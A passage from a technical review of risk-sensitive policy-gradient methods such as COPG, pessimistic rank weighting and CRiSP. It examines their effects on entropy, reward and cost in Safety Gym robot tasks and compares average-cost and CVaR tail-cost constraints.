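Clipping breaks the balance. Suppose σ has fallen by 5% since the agent collected the batch, and every advantage is −1. Actions more than about 2.25 old standard deviations from the mean have lost over 20% of their probability, so with the usual clipping limit of 0.2 they no longer contribute to the gradient. These actions would have pushed σ down, and the remaining actions leave a net push of about +0.11 on log σ. If every advantage is +1 instead, no action has reached the upper limit, and the net push is zero. With clipping, negative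 advantages can therefore slow the narrowing of the policy, although this push is small compared with the ordinary push of −2 in the example with return −z².

*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a 7-billion-parameter language model. Updates that hit the lower limit would typically have reduced entropy, while those that hit the upper limit would have raised it. This explains why the common modification of relaxing only the upper limit keeps entropy higher.

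Repeated updates on each batch do not seem to preserve entropy by themselves. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* reports that they make entropy collapse worse. Xu and colleagues compared eight updates per batch with one, and entropy fell almost identically in both runs, from about 0.25 to nearly zero, mostly in the first 50 training steps. But their single-update run used a learning rate 2.83 times as high, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of updates.

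In a small batch, the average of z² − 1 is not exactly zero, so a common shift moves σ at random. This should matter little in Safety Gym, where a batch of 30 episodes of 1,000 steps contains 30,000 actions. The average then has a standard error of about 0.008, and the error is about as likely to narrow the policy as to widen it.

Language models are more exposed to sampling effects because a batch contains only a tiny fraction of the possible answers. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* proves that failed answers can lower the probability of every answer in the batch, including the successful ones, if the gradients of the sampled answers point in similar directions and those of the failures are large enough. The lost probability then goes to answers outside the batch, and if those were unlikely before, entropy can rise. This resembles the intuition of Markowitz and colleagues, but it depends on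 shared parameters and sparse sampling.

### The clipped-objective policy gradient

C3PO, the algorithm of Markowitz and colleagues, differs from standard PPO in its clipped objective as well as in its rank weights. Markowitz and Staley studied this objective separately, with every episode counting equally, and named it the clipped-objective policy gradient, or COPG. PPO maximises ρA within its clipping limits. COPG replaces ρA with A log π and clips the ratio at the same points:

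min( A log π, A log( clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × π_old ) ),

where π_old is the probability of the action when the agent collected the batch.

Inside the limits, the gradient of PPO's objective is ρA∇log π and that of COPG is A∇log π. COPG's gradient is therefore 1/ρ times PPO's:

∇COPG / ∇PPO = π_old / π.

COPG and PPO take the same first step on each batch, since ρ = 1. After that, good actions tend to be more probable than they were at the start of the batch, and bad ones less probable. COPG's gradient is 9% weaker than PPO's for a good action with ρ = 1.1, and 11% stronger for a bad action with ρ = 0.9. Markowitz and Staley also give a ratio of 1/(1 ± ε) for clipped actions, but this has no effect because both gradients are zero once an action is clipped.

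Markowitz and Staley call this imbalance pessimistic and expect it to preserve entropy. In an earlier paper, *Policy Optimization With Penalized Point Probability Distance*, Chu (2018) likewise describes PPO's clipping as a deliberately weak preference for good actions and reports that removing it hurts performance badly. Yet Chu calls his proposed alternative "more optimistic than PPO" and also credits it with encouraging exploration. It had the best final score on 32 of 49 Atari games, compared with 11 for PPO, so pessimism about single actions is evidently not the only way to learn well.

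The argument for COPG also relies on signs, and it fails in the example where the mean action is best. After σ has fallen by 5% within a batch, the next push on log σ is about −1.8 with PPO and −2.2 with COPG without clipping, and about −1.11 and −1.19 with clipping at 0.2. COPG narrows the policy slightly faster because it pushes harder away from distant actions, which were the bad ones. As with rank weights, stronger pushes away from bad actions widen the policy only if those actions were close to the mean.

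In Markowitz and Staley's experiments, though, entropy was mostly higher. They kept PPO's settings, changed only the objective, and ran five random seeds for each single-task agent.

| Setting | Performance of COPG | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, a set of simulated robot bodies | higher final reward than PPO and steadier learning | higher than PPO throughout |
| Six Safety Gym tasks, no cost limit | better than PPO on all six; similar to or slightly better than TRPO | typically higher than PPO, with or without the control limits |
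| The same six tasks with a cost limit | more reward than PPO at the target cost, reached about as quickly | not reported |
| MT10, robot manipulation, three seeds | much higher reward and success rate than PPO and TRPO | higher than both |

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) is PPO's more complicated predecessor. On MT10, the final success rate was about the same as that of soft actor-critic, an off-policy method that needs fewer samples. Markowitz and Staley did not test discrete actions.

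These results show that COPG tends to learn better than PPO while keeping higher entropy, but they don't establish why. Early stopping, which ends the updates on a batch once the new policy has moved too far from the old one, could also explain the higher entropy. If COPG reached that threshold sooner, it would take fewer steps per batch and σ would have less chance to shrink.

COPG cannot explain why Markowitz and colleagues found different entropies under their four objectives, because all four used it. But it affects their MT10 pilot, in which C3PO with pessimistic weights did much better than standard PPO. COPG produced a large gain on the same benchmark without rank weights, so the pilot cannot show how much the weights contributed.

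### High entropy without better learning

An agent with higher entropy does not necessarily learn more. In trials with a cost limit, Markowitz and colleagues compared the constrained version of their method with FOCOPS, a constrained method by Zhang, Vuong and Ross. FOCOPS had consistently higher entropy but earned less positive reward at the same cost. Markowitz and colleagues conclude that exploration cannot be the only reason for their method's advantage. The comparison shows that high entropy is not sufficient, but it does not isolate the effect of entropy, because the two methods differ in many other ways.

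Wu and colleagues observed unproductive entropy within a single training run of an 8-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems. They relaxed the upper clipping limit to prevent entropy from collapsing. Between steps 10 and 80, entropy rose sharply and accuracy improved. After step 100, entropy stayed high and unstable while accuracy levelled off. The words at the model's most uncertain points had also become less varied. They included "wait" and "perhaps" early in training, but later were mostly formulaic words such as "so" and "let".

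When Wu and colleagues separated the samples by the sign of their advantage, the samples with negative advantages accounted for most of the rise in entropy. This supports the claim that negative advantages can raise entropy in practice, even though a common shift cancels on the first step. It also weakens Markowitz and colleagues' inference that higher entropy leads to better learning.

A wide Gaussian policy can explore poorly because independent random movements at each of 1,000 steps largely average out. To find a new route, a robot usually has to deviate in the same direction for many steps.

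### Continual attention to weaknesses

Markowitz and colleagues offer a second explanation for their agents' performance. Pessimistic weights focus each update on the situations the agent handles worst. Once it improves there, other situations rank lowest and receive the extra weight. Optimistic weights keep rewarding what already works, so the agent keeps improving at a small part of the task and neglects the rest.

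This explanation doesn't require higher entropy, though weighting bad episodes more heavily can raise it. In the obstacle example, the policy widened because the weights emphasised layouts where the mean action was still wrong. The higher entropy would then be a by-product of emphasising hard layouts, and the agent might have improved just as much with a smaller σ.

An experiment could separate the two explanations fairly easily, because σ does not depend on the state and each robot has only two control dimensions. Researchers could record the two values of σ throughout a pessimistic run, then train an agent with equal weights and force it to use the same values. If it earned as much reward as the pessimistic agent, the wider policy would be enough to explain the gain. They could also train a second agent with pessimistic weights but the smaller σ recorded from an ordinary run. If that agent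 kept the gain, attention to weaknesses would be the better explanation. Neither Markowitz and colleagues nor Markowitz and Staley report such a test.

Two more measurements would help interpret the result. Counting the distinct areas of the floor each agent visits would measure exploration more directly than entropy does, and would include exploration that comes from changes in the mean action. Testing the agents at intervals on a fixed set of layouts would show whether the gains appear first on the layouts with the lowest returns, as the second explanation predicts.

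## Did pessimistic weighting raise reward in the Safety Gym experiments?

Markowitz and colleagues compared training objectives directly in three Safety Gym environments. Agents trained with pessimistic Wang weighting earned more reward in testing than agents trained on the mean, and they scored higher on every other measure in the comparison, including the optimistic one. Each objective had five training runs on one family of tasks, and no independent team appears to have repeated the experiments.

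### Robots, tasks and penalties

The experiments used two simulated robots, Point and Car. Point moves in a plane and has one control for driving forwards or backwards and another for turning. Car has two independently driven wheels and a third that rolls freely. Markowitz and colleagues left out Doggo, the remaining standard robot, because it takes about ten times as long to train.

Each robot had three tasks. In Goal, it drives to a target, and a new target appears as soon as it arrives. In Button, it presses a sequence of buttons and must avoid the wrong ones. In Push, it pushes a box to a series of positions. The robot repeats the task as often as it can within an episode's 1,000 steps. It earns reward for each completion and smaller amounts for progress toward it.

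All six environments were level 2, the level with the most obstacles. Markowitz and colleagues chose them partly because the obstacles and random layouts make results vary widely. This variation gives a method that ranks episodes larger differences to learn from. If pessimism helps mainly when hard layouts cause the bad episodes, the gains may be smaller on tasks where every episode starts the same way.

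Safety Gym counts at most one cost event per step, even if several things go wrong at once. In the runs without a cost limit, each event subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward: 0.075 in Goal, 0.05 in Button and 0.025 in Push. An episode with 100 cost events therefore loses 7.5 points in Goal and 2.5 in Push. Markowitz and colleagues set the penalties by hand, choosing values that gave reasonable learning on each task.

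Each configuration used five random seeds. The policy and value networks had two hidden layers of 256 units. The other settings matched those of the baseline agents published with Safety Gym as closely as possible. Those baselines weight all episodes equally, so their settings are unlikely to favour pessimistic training.

### Results for four training objectives

The direct comparison used PointGoal2, CarButton2 and PointPush2, one environment for each task. The agents differed only in their training objective, which was the mean, the prospect-theory value, or the Wang objective with η = 0.5 or −0.5. Markowitz and colleagues then tested each trained network on 1,000 episodes in which the robot always took its policy's most probable action. The table gives the mean test reward after penalties.

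| Training objective | PointGoal2 | CarButton2 | PointPush2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.6 ± 0.3 | 11.5 ± 1.2 | 4.1 ± 0.6 |
| Prospect theory | 15.2 ± 1.4 | 11.8 ± 1.2 | 3.9 ± 1.5 |
| Optimistic, η = −0.5 | 11.0 ± 3.2 | 8.7 ± 1.0 | 3.2 ± 2.1 |
| Pessimistic, η = 0.5 | 17.9 ± 0.4 | 16.7 ± 0.5 | 9.3 ± 2.1 |

Pessimistic training beat training on the mean by 2.3 points on PointGoal2 and by 5.2 on each of the other two tasks. These are gains of 15%, 45% and 127%, but the percentages depend on the penalties, since a larger penalty would lower the baseline reward.

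The ± figures measure variation across the five networks, but Markowitz and colleagues don't say whether they are standard deviations or standard errors. If they are standard deviations, the three gains are between 5 and 10 times their standard errors, which is strong evidence even with only five networks. If they are standard errors, the first two gains are still at least 4 times their standard errors, but the gain on PointPush2 is only 2.4 times its standard error and just misses the usual 5% significance threshold.

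Only training with more seeds would reduce the uncertainty, because nearly all of it comes from differences between training runs. More test episodes would hardly help, since with 1,000 episodes the mean reward of a single network is already accurate to about 0.1 to 0.3 points.

Optimistic training had the lowest mean in every environment, but on PointPush2 it was only 0.9 below training on the mean, well within the variation between seeds. Prospect-theory training came close to training on the mean throughout, perhaps because it gives extra weight to both the worst and the best episodes. But it also changes the utility of each return, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights.

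Part of the gain could come from fewer penalties rather than more completed tasks. On PointGoal2, 31 fewer cost events per episode would account for the whole gain. The corresponding figures are 104 on CarButton2 and 208 on PointPush2, where each penalty is small. The pessimistic agents had lower costs, but the published test results combine reward and penalties, so they do not show how much each contributed.

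### Why the optimistic measure matters

A preference for safe outcomes could not by itself produce these results. If training always found the best policy for its objective, the agents trained on the mean would have the highest mean reward, and the optimistic agents would have the highest optimistic value. The pessimistic agents would score highest only on the pessimistic measure, and their mean reward would probably be lower.

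The next table compares agents trained on each measure with the pessimistic agents on that same measure.

| Test measure | Environment | Agents trained on this measure | Pessimistic agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | PointGoal2 | 15.6 | 17.9 |
| | CarButton2 | 11.5 | 16.7 |
| | PointPush2 | 4.1 | 9.3 |
| Prospect-theory value | PointGoal2 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| | CarButton2 | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| | PointPush2 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
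| Optimistic Wang value | PointGoal2 | 14.0 | 20.2 |
| | CarButton2 | 13.8 | 20.7 |
| | PointPush2 | 5.2 | 11.8 |

All the agents used the same kind of network, so the others could also have learned the policies that the pessimistic agents found. On PointGoal2, training on the mean therefore ended at least 2.3 points below the highest mean it could have reached. The gain comes from better optimisation, because pessimistic weights led the agents to policies that also suited the other objectives.

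The spread of returns supports this reading. For normally distributed returns, the optimistic Wang value exceeds the pessimistic one by one standard deviation when η is ±0.5. Compared with training on the mean, pessimistic training narrowed this gap from 6.1 to 4.9 on PointGoal2 and from 9.6 to 8.5 on CarButton2, but widened it from 4.1 to 5.2 on PointPush2. Its main effect was to move the whole distribution upwards. On PointPush2, even the pessimistic value of the pessimistic agents (6.6) was higher than the optimistic value of the agents trained on the mean (6.1).

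The mean provides the cleanest of these comparisons, because the simplified gradient estimate distorts the optimistic objective but not the mean.

Testing without random actions may also have lowered the scores of the optimistic and prospect-theory agents on their own measures. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* proves that the best policy for an objective that distorts probabilities may need to choose its actions at random. A deterministic policy is enough to maximize the mean if the agent can observe the full state.

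Sampling also matters because the pessimistic agents had wider policies. An agent trained with large random movements may learn to stay farther from obstacles, then do especially well once those movements stop. This can't be the whole explanation, because Markowitz and colleagues also found higher total reward with pessimistic weighting during training, while actions were still being sampled.

The results do not show why training on the mean produced lower reward. The agents may have settled on mediocre policies, or they may have learned more slowly and would have caught up with more training. Markowitz and colleagues also do not report an equal-weight run with an entropy bonus, which might have reduced the difference by keeping the policy more random. They measured policy entropy but not which areas the robots visited, so the experiments provide much better evidence for higher reward than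 for better exploration.

### Comparison with PPO and TRPO

Markowitz and colleagues also compared their pessimistic agents with PPO and TRPO in all six environments. In five, the pessimistic agents with η = 0.5 had higher total reward and lower cost than either method. In the sixth, they needed a milder setting, η = 0.25, to achieve both.

Five out of six is the fairer count, because PPO and TRPO kept their standard settings, whereas the pessimistic method was rerun with a different η in the environment where it had first failed. A user with a new task would also have to choose η. Markowitz and colleagues recommend starting at 0.5 and moving down towards zero if necessary, which requires extra training runs.

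The comparison with PPO does not isolate the effect of the weights, because the pessimistic agents also used COPG, a changed clipping rule. Markowitz and Staley found that COPG without rank weights outperformed PPO in all six environments, so some of the advantage over PPO would probably remain without pessimism. The comparison of four objectives avoids this problem because every agent in it used COPG.

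TRPO is a more useful baseline. COPG with equal weights only matched or slightly outperformed it, whereas the pessimistic agents beat it on both reward and cost in five environments. This suggests that the weights improve performance beyond the effect of the clipping rule, but the argument combines results from two papers, and Markowitz and Staley give no numerical scores for these tasks.

A complete test would run equal weights and pessimistic weights, each with PPO's clipping and with COPG. Results are missing only for pessimistic weights with PPO's clipping, the combination that would show whether the weights help people who keep standard PPO. Running all four combinations in all six environments would also test the weights directly in CarGoal2, PointButton2 and CarPush2, which the comparison of four objectives left out.

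### How much pessimism?

Markowitz and colleagues varied η on PointButton2. Total reward was similar over a broad range of positive values centred on 0.5, from equal weighting up to the point where the agent began to ignore its good episodes too much. Costs fell as η increased to that point.

The Wang slope formula shows how quickly good episodes lose influence. The last column below estimates how many equally weighted episodes would carry as much information as a weighted batch of 30. It uses the standard formula for effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For Wang weighting, this is about 30 × exp(−η²).

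| η | Weight at the 5th percentile | Weight at the median | Weight at the 95th percentile | Effective number of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 30 |
| 0.25 | 1.46 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 2.01 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 23 |
| 0.75 | 2.59 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 17 |
| 1 | 3.14 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 11 |

At η = 0.5, the agent loses less than a quarter of its effective data and still learns from its best episodes. At η = 1, it loses almost two-thirds. These figures are only a rough guide, because an episode that exposes a weakness may teach the agent more than one that goes well. But they help explain why a wide range of moderate values could work while extreme ones do not.

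A broad plateau makes it less likely that 0.5 was a lucky choice of η. Markowitz and colleagues describe the trends as fairly general across environments, though they present the full sweep only for PointButton2. The best range isn't the same everywhere, since one environment needed η = 0.25.

### The pilot on robot manipulation

The only test of the risk-sensitive method outside Safety Gym was the MT10 pilot, where it did much better than standard multi-task PPO. Its final success rate was similar to the published result for multi-task soft actor-critic.

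COPG with equal weights later reached about the same level, so the pessimistic weights may have added little to the final success rate, though they could still have sped up learning. This conclusion is tentative because Markowitz and Staley did not run the two methods side by side.

The pilot's policy also differed from the one in Safety Gym, because the spread of its actions depended on the state and shared network layers with the mean action. The agent could therefore act precisely in one task and vary its actions in another. The Safety Gym explanation, that pessimism kept one global spread from shrinking, is thus hard to apply to the pilot. Markowitz and colleagues call the results initial and say the findings need further experiments and validation.

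### Replication and related results

Markowitz and colleagues posted their code and configurations online, which should make the experiments fairly easy to repeat. But nobody appears to have published an independent replication, or any study that reuses the code, since the paper came out in 2023. Markowitz and Staley used the same environments, but Markowitz is the lead author of both papers, and the work with Staley gives every episode equal weight, so it does not test pessimism about returns.

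The closest later work, *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, compares its algorithm with earlier methods that perturb the policy's parameters. The algorithm is meant to match given human preferences, so the paper does not examine whether pessimism leads to a higher mean return.

Other methods have produced results in the same direction. *Towards Efficient Risk-Sensitive Policy Gradient* (2024) reports that risk-sensitive training can converge and stabilise faster than risk-neutral training on CartPole, MiniGrid grid worlds and a robot-navigation task. Faster convergence is a weaker result than higher final reward, but it fits the idea that changing the objective can make learning easier.

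Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, say that earlier experiments suggest stricter, risk-sensitive safety constraints can improve performance even under risk-neutral evaluation. Their agent matched or outperformed existing baselines on several tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. But it applies risk sensitivity to constraints, so its success does not confirm that ranking episodes and giving the worst ones more weight raises reward.

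## Does pessimistic weighting make an agent safer?

In the Safety Gym runs described so far, each cost event took a fixed amount off the reward. The pessimistic agents ended with fewer cost events than PPO and TRPO in most environments. But their training gave extra weight to episodes with low returns, so it could reduce cost events only where those events lowered the return. A designer who wants direct control over cost events has to limit the cost itself. Markowitz and colleagues also tried this with a limit on average cost, which still allows a few episodes with very high cost.

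### A penalty or a limit

A fixed penalty subtracts a set amount from the agent's reward for each unsafe event. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced Safety Gym, object that a designer has to train the agent to find out how many accidents a given penalty will lead to. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

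A constrained Markov decision process keeps reward and cost apart. The agent maximises its expected reward J_R subject to J_C ≤ d, where J_C is the mean cost of an episode and d is the limit. Most methods turn this back into a penalty but learn the price. They maximise

J_R − λ(J_C − d),

where λ is called the multiplier. After each batch, they add a small multiple of J_C − d to λ. With a limit of 25, a mean cost of 40 and a step size of 0.001, λ rises by 0.015. Once the mean cost drops below 25, λ falls again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned price of constraint violation.

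The multiplier λ tends to lag behind the agent's behaviour. It keeps rising while the agent causes too many accidents, so it may already be too high by the time accidents fall to the limit. The agent then becomes overcautious, λ falls and the accidents return. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this instability a broadly recognised problem even for methods with a single multiplier. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel reduced the oscillation by making λ also respond to the size of the current violation and its rate of change. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also estimates outside disturbances to the violation and corrects for them.

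### High returns can hide high costs

Suppose a robot runs four episodes, and the most productive one is also the most dangerous. The last two columns give the return when each cost event subtracts 0.05 points (the penalty in the Button tasks) or 0.15 points.

| Episode | Task reward | Cost events | Return at 0.05 per event | Return at 0.15 per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
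| B | 8 | 20 | 7 | 5 |
| C | 12 | 40 | 10 | 6 |
| D | 22 | 160 | 14 | −2 |

At the lower price, episode D has the best return, so pessimistic weighting gives it the least weight. D's centred coefficient is 4.3 under the lower-of-two objective, compared with 5.4 under the mean objective. Pessimism therefore reduces how strongly the agent learns to imitate D's driving, but the agent still learns to imitate D more than any other episode.

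At the higher penalty, D has the worst return. Its coefficient is −6.4 under the lower-of-two objective and −4.9 under the mean, so pessimism discourages the dangerous driving more strongly. The change happens at a penalty of 0.12, where D's return drops below A's. Pessimism therefore doesn't remove the need to choose the right penalty.

Ray and colleagues make the related objection that any safety method based only on a risk measure of a fixed return does not separate how well the agent does its task from how safely it does it. In Safety Gym, low returns and high costs may occur in the same episodes fairly often, because a robot in a crowded layout has less room to reach its goals and more things to hit. Markowitz and colleagues do not report the correlation between return and cost, which would show how far this explains the lower costs of their pessimistic agents.

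### How CRiSP works

The constrained version of their method is called CRiSP, short for Constrained, Risk-Sensitive Proximal policy optimization. It builds on reward constrained policy optimisation, or RCPO, a method by Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor that learns the price of cost with a multiplier. Each round follows the steps of C3PO, the unconstrained version, with three changes:

1. After running a batch of complete episodes, the agent compares their mean cost with the limit and moves λ by one step.
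2. It fits two critics instead of one, the first to the discounted utility still to come from each state and the second to the discounted cost still to come.
3. Before estimating advantages, it subtracts λ times the cost from the utility of every step, and combines the two critics in the same way.

The rank weights and the clipped updates then work as in C3PO.

Separate critics for reward and cost are useful because λ changes after every batch. A single critic trained on reward minus λ times cost would always be slightly out of date, whereas two critics can be combined using any value of λ.

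The rank weight multiplies both the reward and cost parts of the advantage, so with η = 0.5, an accident in an episode at the 5th percentile counts about five times as much as one in an episode at the 95th. But the multiplier λ responds to the unweighted average cost. If the agent keeps having accidents in its best episodes, λ rises until the average meets the limit, provided training is stable. Rank weights affect which accidents the agent learns to avoid first, but not how many the limit allows.

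The published pseudocode ranks episodes by "full-episode rewards", which could mean the task reward alone or the task reward minus λ times the cost. If it means the task reward alone, accidents would have no direct effect on an episode's rank, and Episode D would get the lowest weight whatever the value of λ.

### Results with a cost limit

Markowitz and colleagues tested CRiSP in all six environments. In each one, they set the cost limit at half the cost of an agent trained with no limit and no penalty for accidents. If that agent had 100 cost events per episode, the limit would be 50. Meeting the limit therefore makes the robot safer than that agent, but not safe in any absolute sense.

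The baselines were RCPO with PPO or TRPO updates, and FOCOPS. Markowitz and colleagues made FOCOPS's training much more stable by changing the optimiser for its multiplier, so they did not compare CRiSP with a weak version of it. They left out constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which had failed to keep to the limits in earlier Safety Gym tests. They also left out OpenAI's own versions of PPO and TRPO with a multiplier. These oscillated unless the multiplier changed very slowly or the limit was very low, and with slow changes they took too long to reach the limit.

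| Measure | Result for CRiSP |
|---|---|
| Positive reward at the cost limit | higher than all three baselines in all six environments |
| Learned price λ | usually lower than RCPO with PPO or TRPO, higher than FOCOPS |
| Effect of raising η | reaches the limit sooner, until the agent neglects its good episodes |
| Computing time | 16% slower than PPO |

The paper plots the rewards but gives no final values, so the size of the gain is uncertain. All methods ended at about the same average cost because they had the same cost limit. The gain is therefore in reward, and the number of accidents stays the same. A designer could presumably use the gain to set a lower limit without losing reward, but Markowitz and colleagues did not test this.

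A low λ suggests that the agent gives up little reward to meet the limit. If training solved the constrained problem exactly, λ would equal the extra reward from allowing one more cost event per episode. But the learned values of λ are not quite comparable between methods. If most accidents happen in low-return episodes, CRiSP's rank weights already give those accidents more weight, so a smaller λ can achieve the same reduction in accidents.

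Part of CRiSP's advantage probably comes from its clipping, because COPG with equal weights also earned more reward than PPO and TRPO when Markowitz and Staley set the same half-cost limits, though they did not include FOCOPS. Markowitz and colleagues varied only the weights in just one set of constrained runs, their tests of η on PointButton2. Reward was similar over a fairly broad range of positive η, and higher values brought the cost to the limit sooner. These results are better evidence that pessimism speeds up cost reduction than that it raises reward under a limit.

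### Accidents during training

Reaching the limit sooner matters if the robot trains in the real world, where accidents do damage. Suppose two agents both start at 100 cost events per episode and fall steadily to 25, one over 1,000 episodes and the other over 3,000. After 3,000 episodes, the faster agent has caused 112,500 events and the slower one 187,500, although their final policies are equally safe.

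Ray and colleagues recommend measuring safety during training with the cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the number of steps over all of training. They treat it separately from the reward and cost of the final policy. Markowitz and colleagues publish cost curves but no cost rates, so they don't show how many accidents CRiSP avoids during training.

CRiSP cannot keep to the limit from the start, because the multiplier rises only after the agent has exceeded it. Averaging over the whole run can also hide violations when a policy oscillates. A policy that alternates between 10 and 40 events per episode averages 25 but exceeds the limit half the time. Pessimistic agents also tend to have wider policies, and their larger random movements could cause more accidents during training. The faster approach to the limit suggests that this effect is small in Safety Gym, or that stronger updates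 against bad episodes outweigh it.

### Average cost and the worst episodes

CRiSP, its baselines and most other constrained methods limit only the average cost. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured the tail using the CVaR of cost at α = 0.1. Because a high cost is bad, this is the average over the tenth of episodes with the highest costs. They used Safety-Gymnasium with a cost limit of 25 and tested each trained policy on 100 episodes without random actions.

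The table shows some of the results for methods that limit average cost. "Lagrangian" means the method learns a multiplier, and SAC is soft actor-critic.

| Method | Task | Return | Mean cost | Mean cost of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
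| SAC-Lagrangian (one run) | PointGoal2 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |

None of the methods brought the worst tenth of episodes within the cost limit on any of the three navigation tasks. Most also exceeded the limit on average, so their mean cost was enough to show that they were unsafe. The exception is CPO, whose mean cost of 19 meets the limit but whose worst episodes cost more than five times the limit.

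Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) found the same gap less often in *BCPPO*, where 18 of 175 trained policies met the limit on average but exceeded it in the tail. *BCPPO* replaces the usual cost with an artificial one that penalizes large actions and adds a spike when the robot's sensor readings are large overall. Hou et al. tested each policy on only 20 episodes, so their 5% tail is the single worst episode.

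Markowitz and colleagues do not report tail costs, which pessimistic weighting could raise or lower. If the worst accidents happen in low-return episodes, rank weights put the most pressure on preventing them. If they happen in high-return episodes like D, rank weights reduce that pressure, and the agent can meet the limit on average cost by removing accidents elsewhere. Testing the final CRiSP and baseline policies on a few hundred episodes each would settle this for Safety Gym.

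### Limiting the tail directly

A stricter approach limits the CVaR of the cost instead of its average. The multiplier then rises whenever the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes exceeds the limit, even if the average over all episodes is low. The main difficulty is estimating the tail, because few episodes fall in it.

Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC) models future costs as normally distributed. Its critic predicts their mean and variance, and at α = 0.1 the estimated CVaR is the mean plus about 1.75 standard deviations. This estimate can be far too low. If an episode costs 0 with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 30. The normal formula gives about 63, but the true CVaR is 100.

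*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) points out this weakness and compares WCSAC with two alternatives. Trust Region CVaR uses an upper bound on the CVaR, and CVaR-CPO learns the quantiles of the cost distribution without assuming a particular shape for it. Both need fresh data from the current policy, which makes them less sample-efficient than WCSAC.

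Papers on tail constraints don't always measure the tail of episode costs. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) constrains the CVaR of cost, but its main benchmark tables report average cost, as Tetteh and Fleming note. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) applies a CVaR limit to quantities measured at each step, such as the robot's speed, and tests it on the simplest robot at level 1. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the cost limit to zero on level-2 tasks. An average cost of zero would leave no tail to control, because cost can't be negative.

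Tetteh and Fleming compared methods by their costs in the worst episodes. Their agent, OQ-SAC, penalises the predicted CVaR of cost and, while collecting data, shifts its actions towards ones that might combine high reward with low cost. They also wrote their own version of WCSAC. Both agents used a fixed multiplier, so the experiment tests a tail penalty rather than a fully learned constraint. Each entry below gives the return, then the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes, for simulated robots that must keep below a speed limit.

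| Task | OQ-SAC | WCSAC | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2868; 0 | 2756; 0 | 3255; 597 |
| Ant | 2656; 0.9 | −683; 4.5 | 2909; 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 1617; 10.7 | 481; 34.3 | 1273; 6.8 |
| Hopper | 877; 1.0 | 1016; 180 | 1164; 97 |

OQ-SAC kept the tail within 25 in every run on three of these tasks and in four of five runs on Walker2d. WCSAC did so in every run on HalfCheetah and Ant, but its return on Ant was so low that the robot had not learned the task.

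A tail penalty doesn't seem necessary on these tasks. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced the CVaR in OQ-SAC with the mean predicted cost, the tail stayed within the limit in every run on HalfCheetah and Hopper, the two tasks they tested. SAC-Lagrangian also met the tail limit on both when they trained it to a lower average cost (10 on HalfCheetah and 5 on Hopper), but they did only one run per setting.

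Navigation was much harder. On four tasks with many hazards, the cost of OQ-SAC's worst tenth of episodes was between 204 and 468. Tetteh and Fleming also tried four kinds of stricter constraint on PointGoal1. One rewarded progress only in states that the agent predicted to be safe, and another gave the agent its remaining cost budget. The other two set the multiplier from the tail of recent episodes, and one of these also used a critic to predict the tail from each state. As the constraints tightened, the return fell towards zero, but the cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130.

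Hou and colleagues obtained a better result on Goal1, a level-1 navigation task, with a version of PPO that gives high-cost episodes more weight. Compared with PPO-Lagrangian, it cut the cost per step in the worst episode from 2.01 to 0.05, while the return fell only from 18.8 to 17.1. But the average cost per step also fell, from 1.46 to 0.02, so most of the improvement came from lower costs overall. On Ant, the same method lost more than three-quarters of the return. The two versions of PPO also used different optimiser settings, and the artificial cost has little to do with hitting obstacles, so the result doesn't contradict Tetteh and Fleming's.

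Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a method can control the tail only if the agent can reliably produce safe, productive episodes. For OQ-SAC on HalfCheetah, every test episode was within the limit and most had high returns. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had high returns, but only 7% of all episodes were safe. The explanation is tentative because the tail was controllable in every speed task and in no navigation task, so the type of task could also account for the difference.

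They varied the difficulty of PointGoal1 by changing the number of hazards, with one training run for each setting. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27, while the mean cost of the worst tenth was 41, 82 and 177. With sixteen hazards, the return dropped to 6.8 and the mean cost of the worst tenth reached 397.

The run with two hazards was an exception. The robot learned almost nothing, with a return of −0.4, and 94 of its 100 test episodes stayed within the limit. But the other six must have had an average cost of at least 177 to produce the reported tail cost of 116, possibly because a robot that barely moves can stay inside a hazard for hundreds of steps.

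## When does pessimism stop an agent from learning?

Pessimistic training can stall when the objective ignores the agent's successful episodes and the rest are equally bad. CVaR is especially prone to this. With α = 0.05 and a batch of 400 episodes, the agent learns only from the worst 20.

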